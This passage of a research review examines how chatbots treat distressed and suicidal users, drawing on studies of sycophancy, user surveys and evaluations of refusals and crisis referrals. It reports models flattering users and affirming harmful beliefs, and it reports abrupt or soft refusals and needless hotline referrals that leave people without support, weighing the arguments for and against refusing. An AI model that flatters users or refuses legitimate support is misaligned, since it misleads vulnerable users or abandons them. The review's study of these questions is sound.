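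The study doesn't prove that making a model warmer must make it less accurate. The researchers' method for making the models warmer included validating language, so the models may have learned some of their agreement directly from the training examples. A developer could instead write examples in which a warm reply tells the user they are mistaken. When the researchers instructed models to be warm without retraining them, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent.

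A user's distress may also change the kind of help a model gives. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (Star, Aquilina and Lin, 2026) split 472 Reddit posts by people seeking support into short pieces and sent them one at a time to two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Another LLM labelled each reply by the support it offered, such as advice, validation or teaching (giving facts, skills or explanations). The researchers used patterns in each model's internal activity to estimate how much distress it attributed to the user.

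As users' estimated distress rose from none to moderate or higher, the share of Llama's replies that taught the user something fell from 35.8% to 8.3%. OLMo's share also fell. The share of Llama's replies that validated the user rose from 28% to 59%, but OLMo's was high throughout, and even the human annotators rarely agreed on what counted as validation. Llama gave advice at a steady rate, while OLMo gave less as distress rose. There is therefore good evidence that these models explained less to distressed users, but much less evidence that they replaced explanation with reassurance. The models rarely estimated that a user had no distress, so the starting figures are based on few replies.

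Explaining less can be the right response, since someone who is crying may not want a lesson. But it was the wrong response in a conversation based on a post by a 16-year-old whose girlfriend was pregnant. By the fourth message he was asking what to buy and where to find parenting courses. Llama's reply gave some general advice, such as staying calm, and told him, "you're going to be an amazing dad!" When the researchers gave the same model the whole post at once, it suggested parenting courses, financial planning and talking to a trusted adult. A single-prompt test would have made the model look better than it was in conversation.

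### Would users accept more disagreement?

Users prefer sycophantic chatbots, so a company that makes its chatbot more critical risks losing them to a rival that agrees with them. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will correct this, and suggest that regulators require companies to test models for sycophancy before release. Letting users choose a style may not help, because most people offered a choice in the repeated-use experiments picked the affirming one.

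Technical difficulty is less of an obstacle. The Stanford team found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. But a more critical model is not necessarily more accurate, and one that objected to everything would be as useless as one that never objected.

The commercial cost may also be lower than these experiments suggest. People who say they would use a chatbot again, minutes after a pleasant conversation, may not pay for it every month. Nearly half of the people offered a choice preferred the neutral or challenging chatbot. In the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues studied, some users had left ChatGPT for rivals because it agreed too readily, and about 8% of the discussion was about instructions for making it less sycophantic. One user had relied on its praise for a project and lost all motivation when they realised that the praise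 meant nothing.

Other users in those discussions would lose something they value. Positive sentiment about affirming replies and serious concern about them each made up roughly 10% of the discussion, though the researchers estimated this by counting emotional words. People who were isolated or had been through trauma wrote that validation helped them recognise abuse, criticise themselves less or get through a mental health crisis, and some credited it with saving their lives.

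One defender of GPT-4o invoked "unconditional positive regard", a principle of Carl Rogers, whose style of therapy Weizenbaum had imitated in ELIZA. Under this principle, a therapist accepts the client as a person but need not approve of every plan. Another defender, who works in mental health, praised the model for telling people that seeking support had taken courage. Both were describing validation, which a corrected model could still offer.

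Someone who has left an abusive partner may need to hear that they were right to go, and a model trained always to raise the other person's perspective could seriously harm them. But a chatbot gets only one side of the story, and a person who is behaving badly may describe a quarrel in similar terms. Users in the same discussions warned that ChatGPT had encouraged people to distance themselves from friends who were trying to help. Making a model disagree a fixed share of the time would help neither kind of user. It could instead ask what happened before taking a side.

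### From quarrels to suicidal crises

None of these experiments tested replies to people in a suicidal crisis. Cheng and colleagues chose low-stakes quarrels to avoid distressing anyone. A half-point drop in willingness to apologise can't be converted into a change in suicide risk.

Affirmation can mean opposite things in a quarrel and in a suicidal crisis. In a quarrel, the user usually wants to hear that they did nothing wrong, so defending them means agreeing with them. But a suicidal person may believe that they are worthless or a burden, so defending them means contradicting them, and agreeing could be deadly. Cheng and colleagues count "You did what's right for you" as sycophantic when a user has just written "I think I did something wrong". By the same logic, their measure might count it as sycophantic to tell a despairing user that they are not to blame, which may be true and what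 the person most needs to hear.

The critical chatbot from the live chats is not a safe alternative either, because it treated people's actions as unjustified regardless of the facts, and someone already full of shame could take that as confirmation. The neutral chatbot in the repeated-use experiments is also unsuitable for a crisis, because its makers removed the validating language that might keep a frightened person talking.

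The rate at which models endorse harmful actions is a poor guide to how they respond to people with suicidal thoughts. The 47% average combines 770 sentences about self-harm with others about rudeness, cheating and petty revenge. Companies train models specifically on suicide, so a model that excuses someone for leaving rubbish in a park may respond differently to a suicidal message. People with suicidal thoughts also may not share the preference for affirmation, and other researchers have asked them directly what they want.

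The result on sadness is the most relevant to users in crisis. A warm model that accepts a sad user's wrong answer about medicine might also accept a sad user's conclusion that nothing will improve. But the study tested only questions with a checkable answer, and the sadness was a sentence added to the question. To test this possibility without putting anyone at risk, researchers could give the original and warm versions of a model the same simulated conversations with a suicidal user, then have clinicians judge the replies without knowing which version wrote them.

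## What people with suicidal thoughts want from a chatbot

Researchers usually exclude people with suicidal thoughts from chatbot experiments, but they can ask these people about the chatbots they already use. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, November 2026) reports a survey of 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

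### From Reddit posts to a questionnaire

The team wanted its questions to reflect how users describe these conversations, so it began with Reddit. It collected 3.3 million posts from 33 forums and used software to find those that resembled sample sentences about both AI use and severe distress, which left 2,008. The researchers closely read 230 of these and sorted what people wrote into eight broad categories, such as why they had turned to AI, what it did and what they wished it had done. They often disagreed on how to label a passage, so the categories are more useful for developing questions than for measuring how common anything is.

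The team then recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. To qualify, people must have used a chatbot for emotional or mental health support in the past 12 months. In that period, they must also have had suicidal thoughts, self-harmed, received emergency or inpatient psychiatric care, or had symptoms of or treatment for a diagnosed condition.

The survey respondents were fairly unwell. In the year before the survey, 37.1% had thought about killing themselves and 10.4% had stayed overnight in a psychiatric unit. In the month before it, 43.1% had been seriously distressed. The respondents' average age was 38, so the survey provides little evidence about teenagers.

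Participants answered once, from memory, about any chatbots they had used over the year. The researchers saw none of the conversations and did not analyse different models separately.

### Not wanting to be a burden

The most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person, which 62.4% chose. Fear of being judged or misunderstood came next (53.0%). Fewer said professional help was unaffordable (30.7%) or not available soon enough (29.2%).

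Most of these participants (71.3%) were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both, partly because being treated for a diagnosed condition was one way to qualify for the study. Being in care doesn't mean that help is available when someone needs it. Only 49.0% were in therapy, and a weekly appointment doesn't provide help in the middle of the night. Still, the scarcity of human care can't be the whole reason people who have a therapist take some of their troubles to ChatGPT.

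For 49.0% of respondents, the most important reason concerned other people, such as burdening them or being judged by them, while 18.8% gave cost or delay. Some of the gap is probably because the questionnaire offered four reasons about other people and only two about cost or delay. The average was about 12% per reason in the first group and 9% in the second. Burdening others was the main reason for 17.8%, so for most people who selected it, it was one of several reasons.

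At least 22% of participants had someone they trusted but still held back to avoid burdening anyone, since only 40.1% said they had no one they trusted. Vecchione and colleagues also heard from people who did not want to wear out their friends.

Others held back from seeking professional help. Some (27.7%) thought their problem was not serious enough, and 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that nobody could look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease, if they went into hospital. If a chatbot urges this person to seek emergency care without taking his care into account, the advice will seem impossible to follow.

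The worry about being a burden matters especially in suicide. According to one influential theory, the desire to die arises when people feel both that they don't belong and that they are a burden on others. *First- and Second-Generation Psychological Theories of Suicidal Behaviour* traces this theory to Joiner (2005). The survey asked only about not wanting to worry a friend, which is much milder than believing that everyone would be better off without you, but the two could be connected. *The role of perceived burdensomeness and thwarted belongingness in suicide disclosure likelihood* found that people who felt more of a burden said they were less likely to tell anyone they knew about future suicidal thoughts. The sense of not belonging explained more than the sense of being a burden did about the link between people's relationships and their willingness to speak up.

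Talking to a chatbot may also prolong the worry about burdening others. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated how inconvenient they would find it. Someone who always takes their distress to a chatbot never finds out whether a friend would have minded. One 21-year-old participant with suicidal thoughts wanted to stop using AI for support but couldn't, and suspected that they had pushed people away "with the excuse of not wanting to burden them". The survey can't show how common this is, and some people are right to expect that others will respond badly.

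*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller survey of 53 Americans who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. Fear of being a burden (26%) was slightly less common than fear of judgement (33%) and having no professional or peer available at the time (32%). Participants wrote their reasons in their own words, which tends to produce lower figures than a checklist. Lack of access may also matter more during a crisis than in everyday use.

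Both surveys recruited only people who had already used AI in this way. Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety where they would look for help if they had suicidal thoughts. They were less inclined to turn to a chatbot than to friends and family or to professionals. Not wanting to burden others helps explain why some people choose chatbots, but it doesn't follow that most people with suicidal thoughts would rather talk to one.

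### Similar benefits, more harm

In the larger survey, 74.8% of participants found AI helpful or relieving often or very often, and 3.0% found it harmful or destabilising that often. People with suicidal thoughts reported about as much benefit as other participants.

People with suicidal thoughts also reported more harm. The researchers counted a reply as "harm-facilitating" if it encouraged or normalised a harmful behaviour, discouraged the user from talking to other people, or reinforced an unrealistic or paranoid belief. In the past year, 54.0% of participants had received at least one such reply. The share was 44.1% among people who had not thought about killing themselves, 66.7% among those who had, and 90.5% among those who had stayed in a psychiatric unit.

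The last figure is 19 out of 21 people, so the true rate among such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. The overall figure also includes people who had received one of these replies only rarely. Most of the people it counts reported reinforced beliefs (46.0% of respondents). Some of the other replies may not have been harmful. Of the 55 people who said a chatbot had encouraged or normalised a harmful behaviour, eight thought it should. They may have had in mind a reply telling them not to be ashamed of self-harming, which a good therapist might also say.

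On the other hand, self-report could miss some of the worst cases. Someone who is still convinced that they have uncovered a conspiracy won't report in a survey that a chatbot reinforced an unrealistic belief. People usually have to recover at least partly before they recognise the problem, and former inpatients may be more likely to have recovered that far.

People who used AI more often did not report more of these replies, so the higher rate among people at risk isn't simply due to heavier use. One likely explanation is that people at risk bring up dangerous subjects such as self-harm more often, which gives a chatbot more chances to normalise them. Another is that being very unwell affects how people interpret or remember a reply. Because the survey measured everything at the same time, it can't show whether bad replies made anyone worse or whether people who were already getting worse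 received more of them.

Of the eight goals in the survey, staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges had the largest gap between how much it mattered to people and how often AI helped with it. The gap was smallest for practical problem-solving. Of the 107 participants who considered it very or extremely important that AI help them stay safe from these urges, 65 said it did so often or almost every time.

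AI was the only mental health support that 16.3% of participants used. Seven in ten of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, compared with 48% of the other participants. A bad reply is especially dangerous for them because nobody else is likely to notice it.

Some people seem to know what a chatbot can't help with. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in Britain with mental health conditions, who found LLMs useful for mild or moderate distress but inadequate for crises and trauma. Their experience of therapy informed this view, and people who have never had therapy may find it harder to judge when a chatbot is inadequate.

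### Honesty, pushback and warmth

Participants also rated how important seven qualities were in an emotional-support chatbot. Honesty about its uncertainty and limits came first, averaging 4.46 out of 5. Respectful pushback scored 4.21, and emotional warmth came last at 3.99.

Respondents still valued warmth, rating it 3.99, almost exactly "very important" on the scale. People may give their highest ratings to what they feel is missing, and nearly everyone had already experienced warmth from a chatbot. These ratings also come from the whole sample, nearly half of whom had had no suicidal thoughts that year.

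The researchers asked about 15 things a chatbot might do. Participants who had experienced one then said whether a chatbot should do it. The table shows nine of the 15. The remaining answers were "it depends on the situation".

| What the chatbot did | Had experienced it | Of these, said it should | Said it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped organise their thoughts | 96.5% | 87.1% | 0.5% |
| Was warm and appropriately validating | 97.5% | 81.5% | 3.6% |
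| Suggested professional or crisis support | 89.1% | 80.3% | 1.7% |
| Offered another perspective or a reality check | 95.0% | 72.3% | 1.0% |
| Promised confidentiality | 47.5% | 69.9% | 12.9% |
| Acted like a human therapist | 83.7% | 33.9% | 19.4% |
| Gave generic or repetitive replies | 81.2% | 8.1% | 64.4% |
| Agreed with everything they said | 73.8% | 6.8% | 68.5% |
| Encouraged or normalised a harmful behaviour | 28.2% | 14.5% | 74.5% |

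Participants wanted validation and disliked sycophancy, and they seem to have distinguished the two easily. But the survey item on sycophancy described something few people would approve of in principle, a chatbot that agreed with everything or told users what they wanted to hear "even when I needed a more honest response". In experiments, the affirming chatbot was still the most popular choice, so people who ask for honesty in a survey may not choose it when they are upset.

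What people want can also be bad for them. An organiser of a support group for obsessive-compulsive disorder told Ajmani and colleagues that seeking reassurance is often one of the compulsions. A chatbot that keeps reassuring someone could make the disorder worse, even if the reassurance is accurate. A more helpful reply might encourage the person to tolerate uncertainty.

Generic replies were nearly as unpopular as sycophantic ones. People who received more of either kind reported worse outcomes, such as feeling more alone or more stuck, and the association was about equally strong for both. One participant said that ChatGPT often forgot what they had told it, which left them feeling worse. A bland reply can seem almost like a refusal to someone who has just described a crisis, even though a developer might consider it safe because it endorses nothing.

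The wish for confidentiality is hard to satisfy honestly. Most people who had received a promise of confidentiality approved of it, yet participants also ranked openness about the limits of privacy second among the seven qualities. A chatbot usually can't promise that nobody will read a conversation. Adam Raine's conversations ended up in court, and Character.AI's were nearly sold in bankruptcy. An honest chatbot would have to tell users this, ideally before they confide in it.

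### What to say to someone who is thinking of suicide

Participants then imagined that someone had told a chatbot, "I'm thinking about killing myself, and part of me wants to do it." They ranked six possible replies. The reply that acknowledged the person and then showed standard crisis resources ranked first, ahead of the one that showed the resources straight away. Participants were divided on immediately connecting the person to a human, which 21.8% ranked best and 24.8% ranked worst.

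The most popular reply is closer to Therabot's approach in a crisis than to the refusal with a referral that Wojciech Pichowicz recommended.

To compare groups, Varadarajan and colleagues divided the six replies into three that gave crisis resources or handed the person over to a human, and three that put conversation first, for example by asking about safety or what kind of help the person wanted. They then subtracted the average rank of the resource replies from that of the conversation replies. Someone who ranked the three resource replies highest would score 5 − 2 = +3, and someone who ranked them lowest would score −3.

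The average score for crisis referrals was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with any, and +0.07 among those with at least two signs of high risk. The people most likely to receive a referral were the least keen on one, though a score near zero means they had no preference on average. The score also combines showing a phone number with connecting someone to a human, so we can't tell which of these the high-risk group liked less.

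What people with suicidal thoughts want from a chatbot is worth taking seriously. People who have been suicidal know more than most about what it is like to receive replies at such a time, and some have had bad experiences with being handed a hotline number. A reply also can't protect someone if it makes them close the app.

But people don't always want what would keep them safe. Someone who intends to die may prefer a conversation because it won't lead to anyone coming to their home. Participants ranked replies to an imagined person, probably at a calmer moment, and might have answered differently during a crisis. Researchers could learn more by asking the same people repeatedly over several months, on both good and bad days.

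The survey is better evidence of which replies people would accept than of which replies save lives, because everyone who answered it had survived. Survivors can say that a long conversation got them through the night, or that they resented a crisis call and are now glad of it. The survey could not include people who died after a gentle conversation that was not enough, or after a hotline number that felt like a dismissal. Their absence could bias the results in either direction.

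### Suggesting a friend

Professional referrals were common and popular, but participants who had received more of them were not detectably more likely to report contacting a professional after talking to AI (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association). People whose chatbot had more often suggested a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of having contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00). Doubling the odds would take a 30% chance to about 46%. These suggestions were also more strongly associated with contacting a professional than professional referrals were.

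One possible explanation is that contacting a friend is a smaller step, and the friend can then help with the next one. Many participants also already had a therapist, so advice to find one was nothing new to them. But the association could also arise because a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling your sister if you have mentioned that you get on with her, and people who get on with a sister are more likely to call someone anyway.

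Professional referrals may still help, despite this result. The plausible range for their odds ratio is 0.66 to 1.86, which is compatible with a worthwhile benefit or some harm. Nearly nine in ten participants had received such a referral, which left few people without one for comparison. Chatbots may also be more likely to refer people who are in worse trouble and find it harder to act. An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning people with mild distress to one kind of suggestion or the other and asking them a week later whom they had contacted.

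Some of the people whose accounts Ajmani and colleagues collected also sought human help after talking to AI. In the crisis they described, 18% then talked to a friend, relative or other peer, and 20% sought professional care. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested it. Only four of the 53 had been actively suicidal, so many may not have thought a helpline was right for them.

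The mental health experts the team interviewed wanted chatbots to prepare people for human contact. A chatbot could ask whether there is somewhere the user could go tomorrow, go through the people in their life who might be supportive, or let them practise what to say. Varadarajan and colleagues propose something similar, including help drafting a short message that asks whether a friend has time to talk. Such a message would suit people who fear being a burden, because the friend could easily say they aren't free.

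Suggesting that someone talk to a friend can also go wrong. In 40% of the crisis accounts, a painful situation with another person set off the crisis. One respondent's problem was with a boyfriend, who was also their only support. Another was distressed about being LGBTQ+, had not come out, and lived among people they described as homophobic. Advice to talk to family could have been dangerous for that person.

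### When affirmation is scarce elsewhere

Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at LGBTQ+ users in *I had nobody to turn to*. In August and September 2026, they surveyed 73 people in 17 countries, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for mental health, gender and sexual health, and relationships. They did not select people for suicidal thoughts, but one participant who had been suicidal said a chatbot had offered many ways to seek help.

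LGBTQ+ participants were 8.5 percentage points less likely than other participants to have consulted a chatbot, averaged over 15 situations such as coping with anxiety or setting boundaries with a partner. The comparison group had only 13 people, so the true difference could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 19 points. A third of transgender participants felt positive about chatbots in general, compared with 72.5% of the other LGBTQ+ participants.

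Those who did turn to chatbots often had few alternatives. Some had nobody else to ask, some couldn't afford a therapist, and some expected a hostile reaction. One lesbian participant in a religious rural area had thought about asking a chatbot about identifying as non-binary, and expected it to be less biased than the people around them.

Participants were split on sycophancy. Some complained of a "yes man" that was "too pro-me", and one warned that a chatbot that never questions users could lead them into danger. Others valued a chatbot that affirmed them, often because they had little support elsewhere. One non-binary trans participant said the search for affirming resources was long and disheartening, and could expose people to transphobia even within the LGBTQ+ community.

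Most of the affirmation that participants described was validation, though Hobbs and colleagues treat it as sycophancy that some users happen to like. A chatbot that tells a gay teenager there is nothing wrong with them may be contradicting everyone around them, and the teenager could badly miss that reply if a correction for sycophancy removed it. The chatbot should still question the teenager's plan to come out tonight to a parent who has threatened to throw them out.

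Participants' belief that chatbots are neutral is more doubtful, because some people in the experiments on ordinary quarrels mistook agreement for impartiality. An isolated user also has fewer people to check a chatbot's advice with.

Privacy also matters more to someone who is not out. Several participants felt safer confiding in a chatbot than in a person, because a chatbot wouldn't judge them or gossip. But one trans man who otherwise liked chatbots would not discuss his gender with them, because he was trying not to "leave a record" that the government might use. If a company alerts a relative when a user shows signs of suicidal thoughts, it could out the user to their family. A chatbot can reduce that risk by asking who the user feels safe with before it suggests contacting anyone.

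## When chatbots refuse or hand over a hotline number

Someone who confides in a chatbot to avoid burdening other people may have nobody else to turn to if it won't discuss suicidal thoughts. Companies add guardrails, the rules and filters that block or redirect risky conversations, because chatbots have agreed with users who were planning suicide. But users who run into a guardrail at a bad moment often feel rejected by the chatbot.

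### Guardrails that feel like rejection

Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people in eight countries who had used generative chatbots for their mental health. Most had used Inflection's chatbot Pi, and most were enthusiastic, but a majority had also found that guardrails disrupted the support they valued. Li, an 18-year-old in Britain, said that when a chatbot rejects someone who has just shown strong emotion, "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people".

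A.D., a 25-year-old American, never learned why the software had flagged one message, and began to avoid anything that might trigger it again. Such avoidance is itself a safety problem, because the software can't detect suicidal thoughts that a user hides to keep a conversation going.

Anna, a 24-year-old from the Czech Republic, told a chatbot about being depressed and not knowing what to do next. It recommended a professional. Anna replied that the local crisis line had not helped, which was why Anna was writing to the chatbot. The chatbot answered that it was only an AI and not as good as a living person. They kept repeating themselves, with Anna, who wanted "acceptance and warm hug", arguing that the chatbot was doing better than the people on the crisis line.

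At the time, most experts advised that a chatbot should switch to a scripted referral whenever a user showed signs of crisis. Siddals and colleagues call this advice oversimplified because it underestimates how much an LLM can help someone in crisis and removes that help when the person most needs it. Several participants had received meaningful support in a crisis when no guardrail interrupted the conversation. The closest any of them came to describing harm was an account of being rejected by a guardrail.

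The interviews are good evidence that guardrails can hurt people, but they don't show that guardrails do more harm than they prevent. The participants were volunteers, mostly with milder conditions, and people whose chatbots had failed them badly were less likely to come forward. The interviews also took place between January and March 2024, when OpenAI's guidelines still required ChatGPT to decline self-harm content, so some of the bluntest refusals may be rarer now.

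Ni and Yang (2025) named this problem "abrupt refusal secondary harm" in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*. They compare a chatbot that suddenly breaks off an emotional conversation to a therapist who ends treatment without warning, which is considered abandonment in professional ethics. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot, unlike a therapist, has not agreed to treat the user. Ni and Yang suggest that the user may feel ashamed and become less willing to seek help from anyone. Their paper is a viewpoint that draws on users' reports, including an anonymous social media post, and has no new data on how often this harm occurs.

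### How users and clinicians judge refusals

For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people in the United States about refusals. The August 2025 survey included 32 people who used LLMs for mental health support and 21 who worked in mental health. Only 13 of the users had been refused while seeking support, so all participants rated written scenarios based on news reports and Reddit posts.

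On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, where 4 is neutral, clinicians rated the refusals 4.07 on average and users rated them 3.64. The two groups together rated the long-term effects (4.07) more favourably than the effects in the first few hours (3.49).

The gap between clinicians and users is small compared with the disagreement within each group (standard deviations of 1.70 and 1.92), and could easily be due to chance in a sample this size. The long-term ratings are guesses about imagined cases, because nobody followed a user for weeks after a refusal. Most of the scenarios also came from online complaints, and people rarely post about a refusal that helped them.

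Tang and colleagues then interviewed six of the users and ten of the clinicians. They concluded that the effect of a refusal depends on what happens before and after it, and divided the experience into five stages: expectation, trigger, wording, referral and aftermath.

Users can form expectations of a chatbot before it ever refuses them. One user had read newspaper articles about people who talked to AI characters, and had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend. When it declined a topic, the user was furious, because a friend is "supposed to talk to me about everything". Companies that make a chatbot sound like a friend can make its refusals hurt more.

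A chatbot's refusal or referral often results from a misunderstanding. One user mentioned, while chatting about getting older, that a single drink was now tiring. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and recommended a doctor. The user had not asked for advice, and began to wonder who might be reading the conversation and what they would do with it.

Users disagreed about wording. One felt ashamed when a chatbot told her flatly, "I can't talk about that", but she came to prefer this to a soft refusal, in which the chatbot seems to carry on while steering towards stock phrases, because she could at least tell when it was refusing. The soft kind, she said, "pollutes the voice of the thing that's supposed to support you". Her experience suggests that developers would be wrong to assume a gentler refusal is always better.

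How people responded to a referral depended on what help they could reach. The user who had been furious later decided that ChatGPT had been right to suggest getting help, and mentioned living ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Another user avoided 988, the American crisis line, because she feared it would trace her location or police would come to her door. That can happen when a crisis line believes a caller is in imminent danger.

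After a refusal, some users came to accept it and others moved to a different chatbot. One accepted that the chatbot was only trying to be safe, but "still felt like nobody could help me". A clinician compared these reactions with those of clients after she has to act on their suicidal intent. Clients are often angry and say they will never tell her anything again, but she can usually try to rebuild their trust at later sessions, whereas a chatbot rarely tries to do so after a refusal.

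### When safety messages interrupt therapy

A chatbot can also fail someone without openly refusing to help, by soothing them or offering a crisis line when they need to keep facing something painful. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two established treatments.

Prolonged exposure is a therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. People with the disorder tend to avoid memories of the trauma, which brings relief but prolongs the fear. In the central exercise, the patient recounts the memory in detail while the therapist helps them keep going and regularly asks how distressed they are. The patient learns from experience that they can survive the distress. If the therapist interrupts the exercise to calm them down, the patient feels better for the moment but has again avoided the memory, which strengthens the habit the exercise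 is meant to break.

Woebot used cognitive restructuring, a CBT exercise in which a client learns to question a distressing thought. A therapist who responds to the thought with a hotline number leaves it unexamined, and the client may conclude that it is too dangerous to discuss.

The researchers had four models reply as the therapist at 250 moments in AI-written exposure sessions. Clinical experts had checked the general quality of these sessions. The researchers also gave the models 146 restructuring exercises, plus 29 versions with added signs of distress. Three other AI models judged the replies.

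In one exposure scenario, a client relives a car crash and describes being frozen, shaking and unable to answer someone who is shouting. The reference answer is only a request for a distress rating. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite told the client to notice their feet on the floor, assured them they were safe, and suggested a crisis line if they could not keep themselves safe. In 49 cases it responded to a memory as if it were a present emergency. It told one client recalling a hostage-taking to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene.

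The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, for the 175 exposure scenarios that an AI model classified as close to a crisis. The last two columns cover all 250.

| Model | Acknowledged distress | Therapeutically appropriate | Judges' flags for inserted crisis resources | Replies with "you are safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 2 | 34.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 1.00 | 0.61 | 83 | 36.8% |
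| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.00 | 0.62 | 139 | 41.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.90 | 0.48 | 50 | 1.6% |

Three of the models acknowledged the client's distress every time, but two of those three often gave replies that the judges considered wrong for the therapy. A test that measured only warmth would have missed this. GPT-OSS-20B also returned 20 empty or nearly empty replies, most of them in these near-crisis scenarios.

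The judges flagged inserted crisis resources 274 times. These seem to be individual judges' verdicts, so a single reply could be counted up to three times. Even so, the difference between Gemini's 139 and Sonnet's 2 is too large to dismiss, and it shows that a model can acknowledge severe distress without giving a hotline number.

Appropriateness scores fell further, to between 0.22 and 0.33 for three of the models, when the client seemed to be at imminent risk. These scores are too unreliable to use, because there were only six such scenarios and the paper gives two different scores for Sonnet (0.72 and 0.33).

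#### Can AI judges recognise good therapy?

No clinician scored the replies, and the AI judges disagreed about what counts as good therapy. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average appropriateness score of 0.52, while GPT-5.4 gave 0.90. All three judges agreed only 53% of the time. Suhas and colleagues think Opus scored the replies as part of an exposure exercise, while GPT-5.4 scored them as ordinary supportive chat. The phrase "you are safe" also casts doubt on the scores. Suhas and colleagues call it contraindicated during exposure, but Sonnet used it in a third of its replies and still scored best.

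The restructuring results are harder to accept. On the 146 ordinary exercises, every model did well and almost none added safety messages. The harder versions put a line such as "I've been having thoughts of hurting myself" before an everyday problem such as housework. Sonnet added a safety message in 31% of these cases, usually by acknowledging the disclosure, doing the exercise and checking on the client's safety at the end. The paper counts this as interference and describes Qwen and Gemini, which added nothing, as robust. But a good therapist who hears that a client has thought about self-harm asks about it before discussing the housework, so Sonnet's reply may have been the best of the three.

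The title's claim about safety training also goes beyond the evidence. The study compared four finished models rather than one model before and after safety training, so it can't show what caused the unwanted soothing. The instructions given to the models may matter as much as their safety training. In the restructuring test, the researchers told the models to stay in the therapist's role and mention crisis resources only if the client was in imminent danger. The paper describes no such instruction for the exposure test, where most of the problems occurred.

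### The case for refusing or redirecting

Exposure therapy also relies on a trained therapist who has judged the patient ready, is watching how they cope and will see them again next week. Someone alone at night who starts describing an assault to ChatGPT has no such therapist. Telling them to feel their feet on the floor and giving them a number to call may be a sensible reply, even though it would be a mistake in a clinic. A general assistant should probably not attempt prolonged exposure.

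The clinicians Tang and colleagues interviewed had similar reasons for wanting chatbots to hand users over to a human. One said that a professional in the room can observe a person's mood, which a chatbot can't. Another said that nobody knows how a user in crisis will interpret the AI's reply, so under the principle of "do no harm" it is best to defer to a human. She accepted that the user might feel abandoned, but thought that any other reply could be misread too.

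Unlike chatbots, clinicians must also take steps to protect a client who seems likely to die by suicide, and they can lose their licence for misconduct. One clinician noted that the boundaries between therapists and patients had developed over time, partly because some professionals abused their patients. An Australian practitioner in *Practitioner Perspectives on the Uses of Generative AI Chatbots* (Goldie, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) could imagine a chatbot as an emergency point of contact, but would not recommend one for anything involving complex risk.

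A chatbot's safeguards can weaken over a long conversation, which is another reason to redirect early. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a study of simulated mental health conversations, recommends that when a chatbot detects high risk, it should calm the user, change the subject and offer human help as soon as possible, instead of continuing to chat or trying to persuade them.

Chatbots may also refer too few people. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research that found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at directing users to help. Of the 27 studies reviewed in *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, 21 reported inadequate crisis detection. The review also cites a study in which guardrails harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments. The same chatbot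 could miss indirect signs of danger and overreact to obvious words.

These arguments are strong reasons for a chatbot not to act as a therapist and to involve other people early, but weaker reasons for it to stop talking. Clinicians mostly see people who did reach care, whereas many chatbot users distrust professionals or can't afford them. These users may have no realistic alternative to an imperfect conversation with a chatbot.

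### Refusing the request, not the person

A chatbot can refuse a request for dangerous information and still respond to a disclosure of despair, even though the two can contain the same words. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight models respond to disclosures by giving them social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another AI model checked each reply for refusal and for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the disclosure, giving false information or affirming a harmful belief.

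Only a few models refused often. Phi-4-mini, a small model, refused 21% to 28% of the time, depending on the set of posts, while most others almost never did. Faulty replies were much more widespread. On posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, the share of replies with at least one fault ranged from 18% to 64% across models.

The researchers then told the models which signs of suicidal thinking each post contained. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on the Reddit posts fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but its faulty replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. When they told Gemma-3-27B that posts from X were about self-harm, the share of its replies with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. The inaccuracies included irrelevant or unreliable support resources and needless advice to escalate. Merely telling a model that a post is about self-harm may lead it to give more and worse referrals.

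A protocol that the researchers wrote with clinicians worked much better. It defined three levels of concern and, for each, how the model should acknowledge the person, ask about immediate safety and suggest support. Faults fell significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the models that had refused most now refused less. With both the protocol and the information about the post, only 1.9% to 3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a fault.

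The improvement may be partly circular, since the protocol required some of the things the checklist measured, such as attention to the disclosure. The test also covered only single replies and didn't include suicidal people's views on whether the new ones helped. But it shows that developers can reduce refusals without accepting more dangerous replies.

### Better ways to set a limit

#### Saying early what the chatbot can't do

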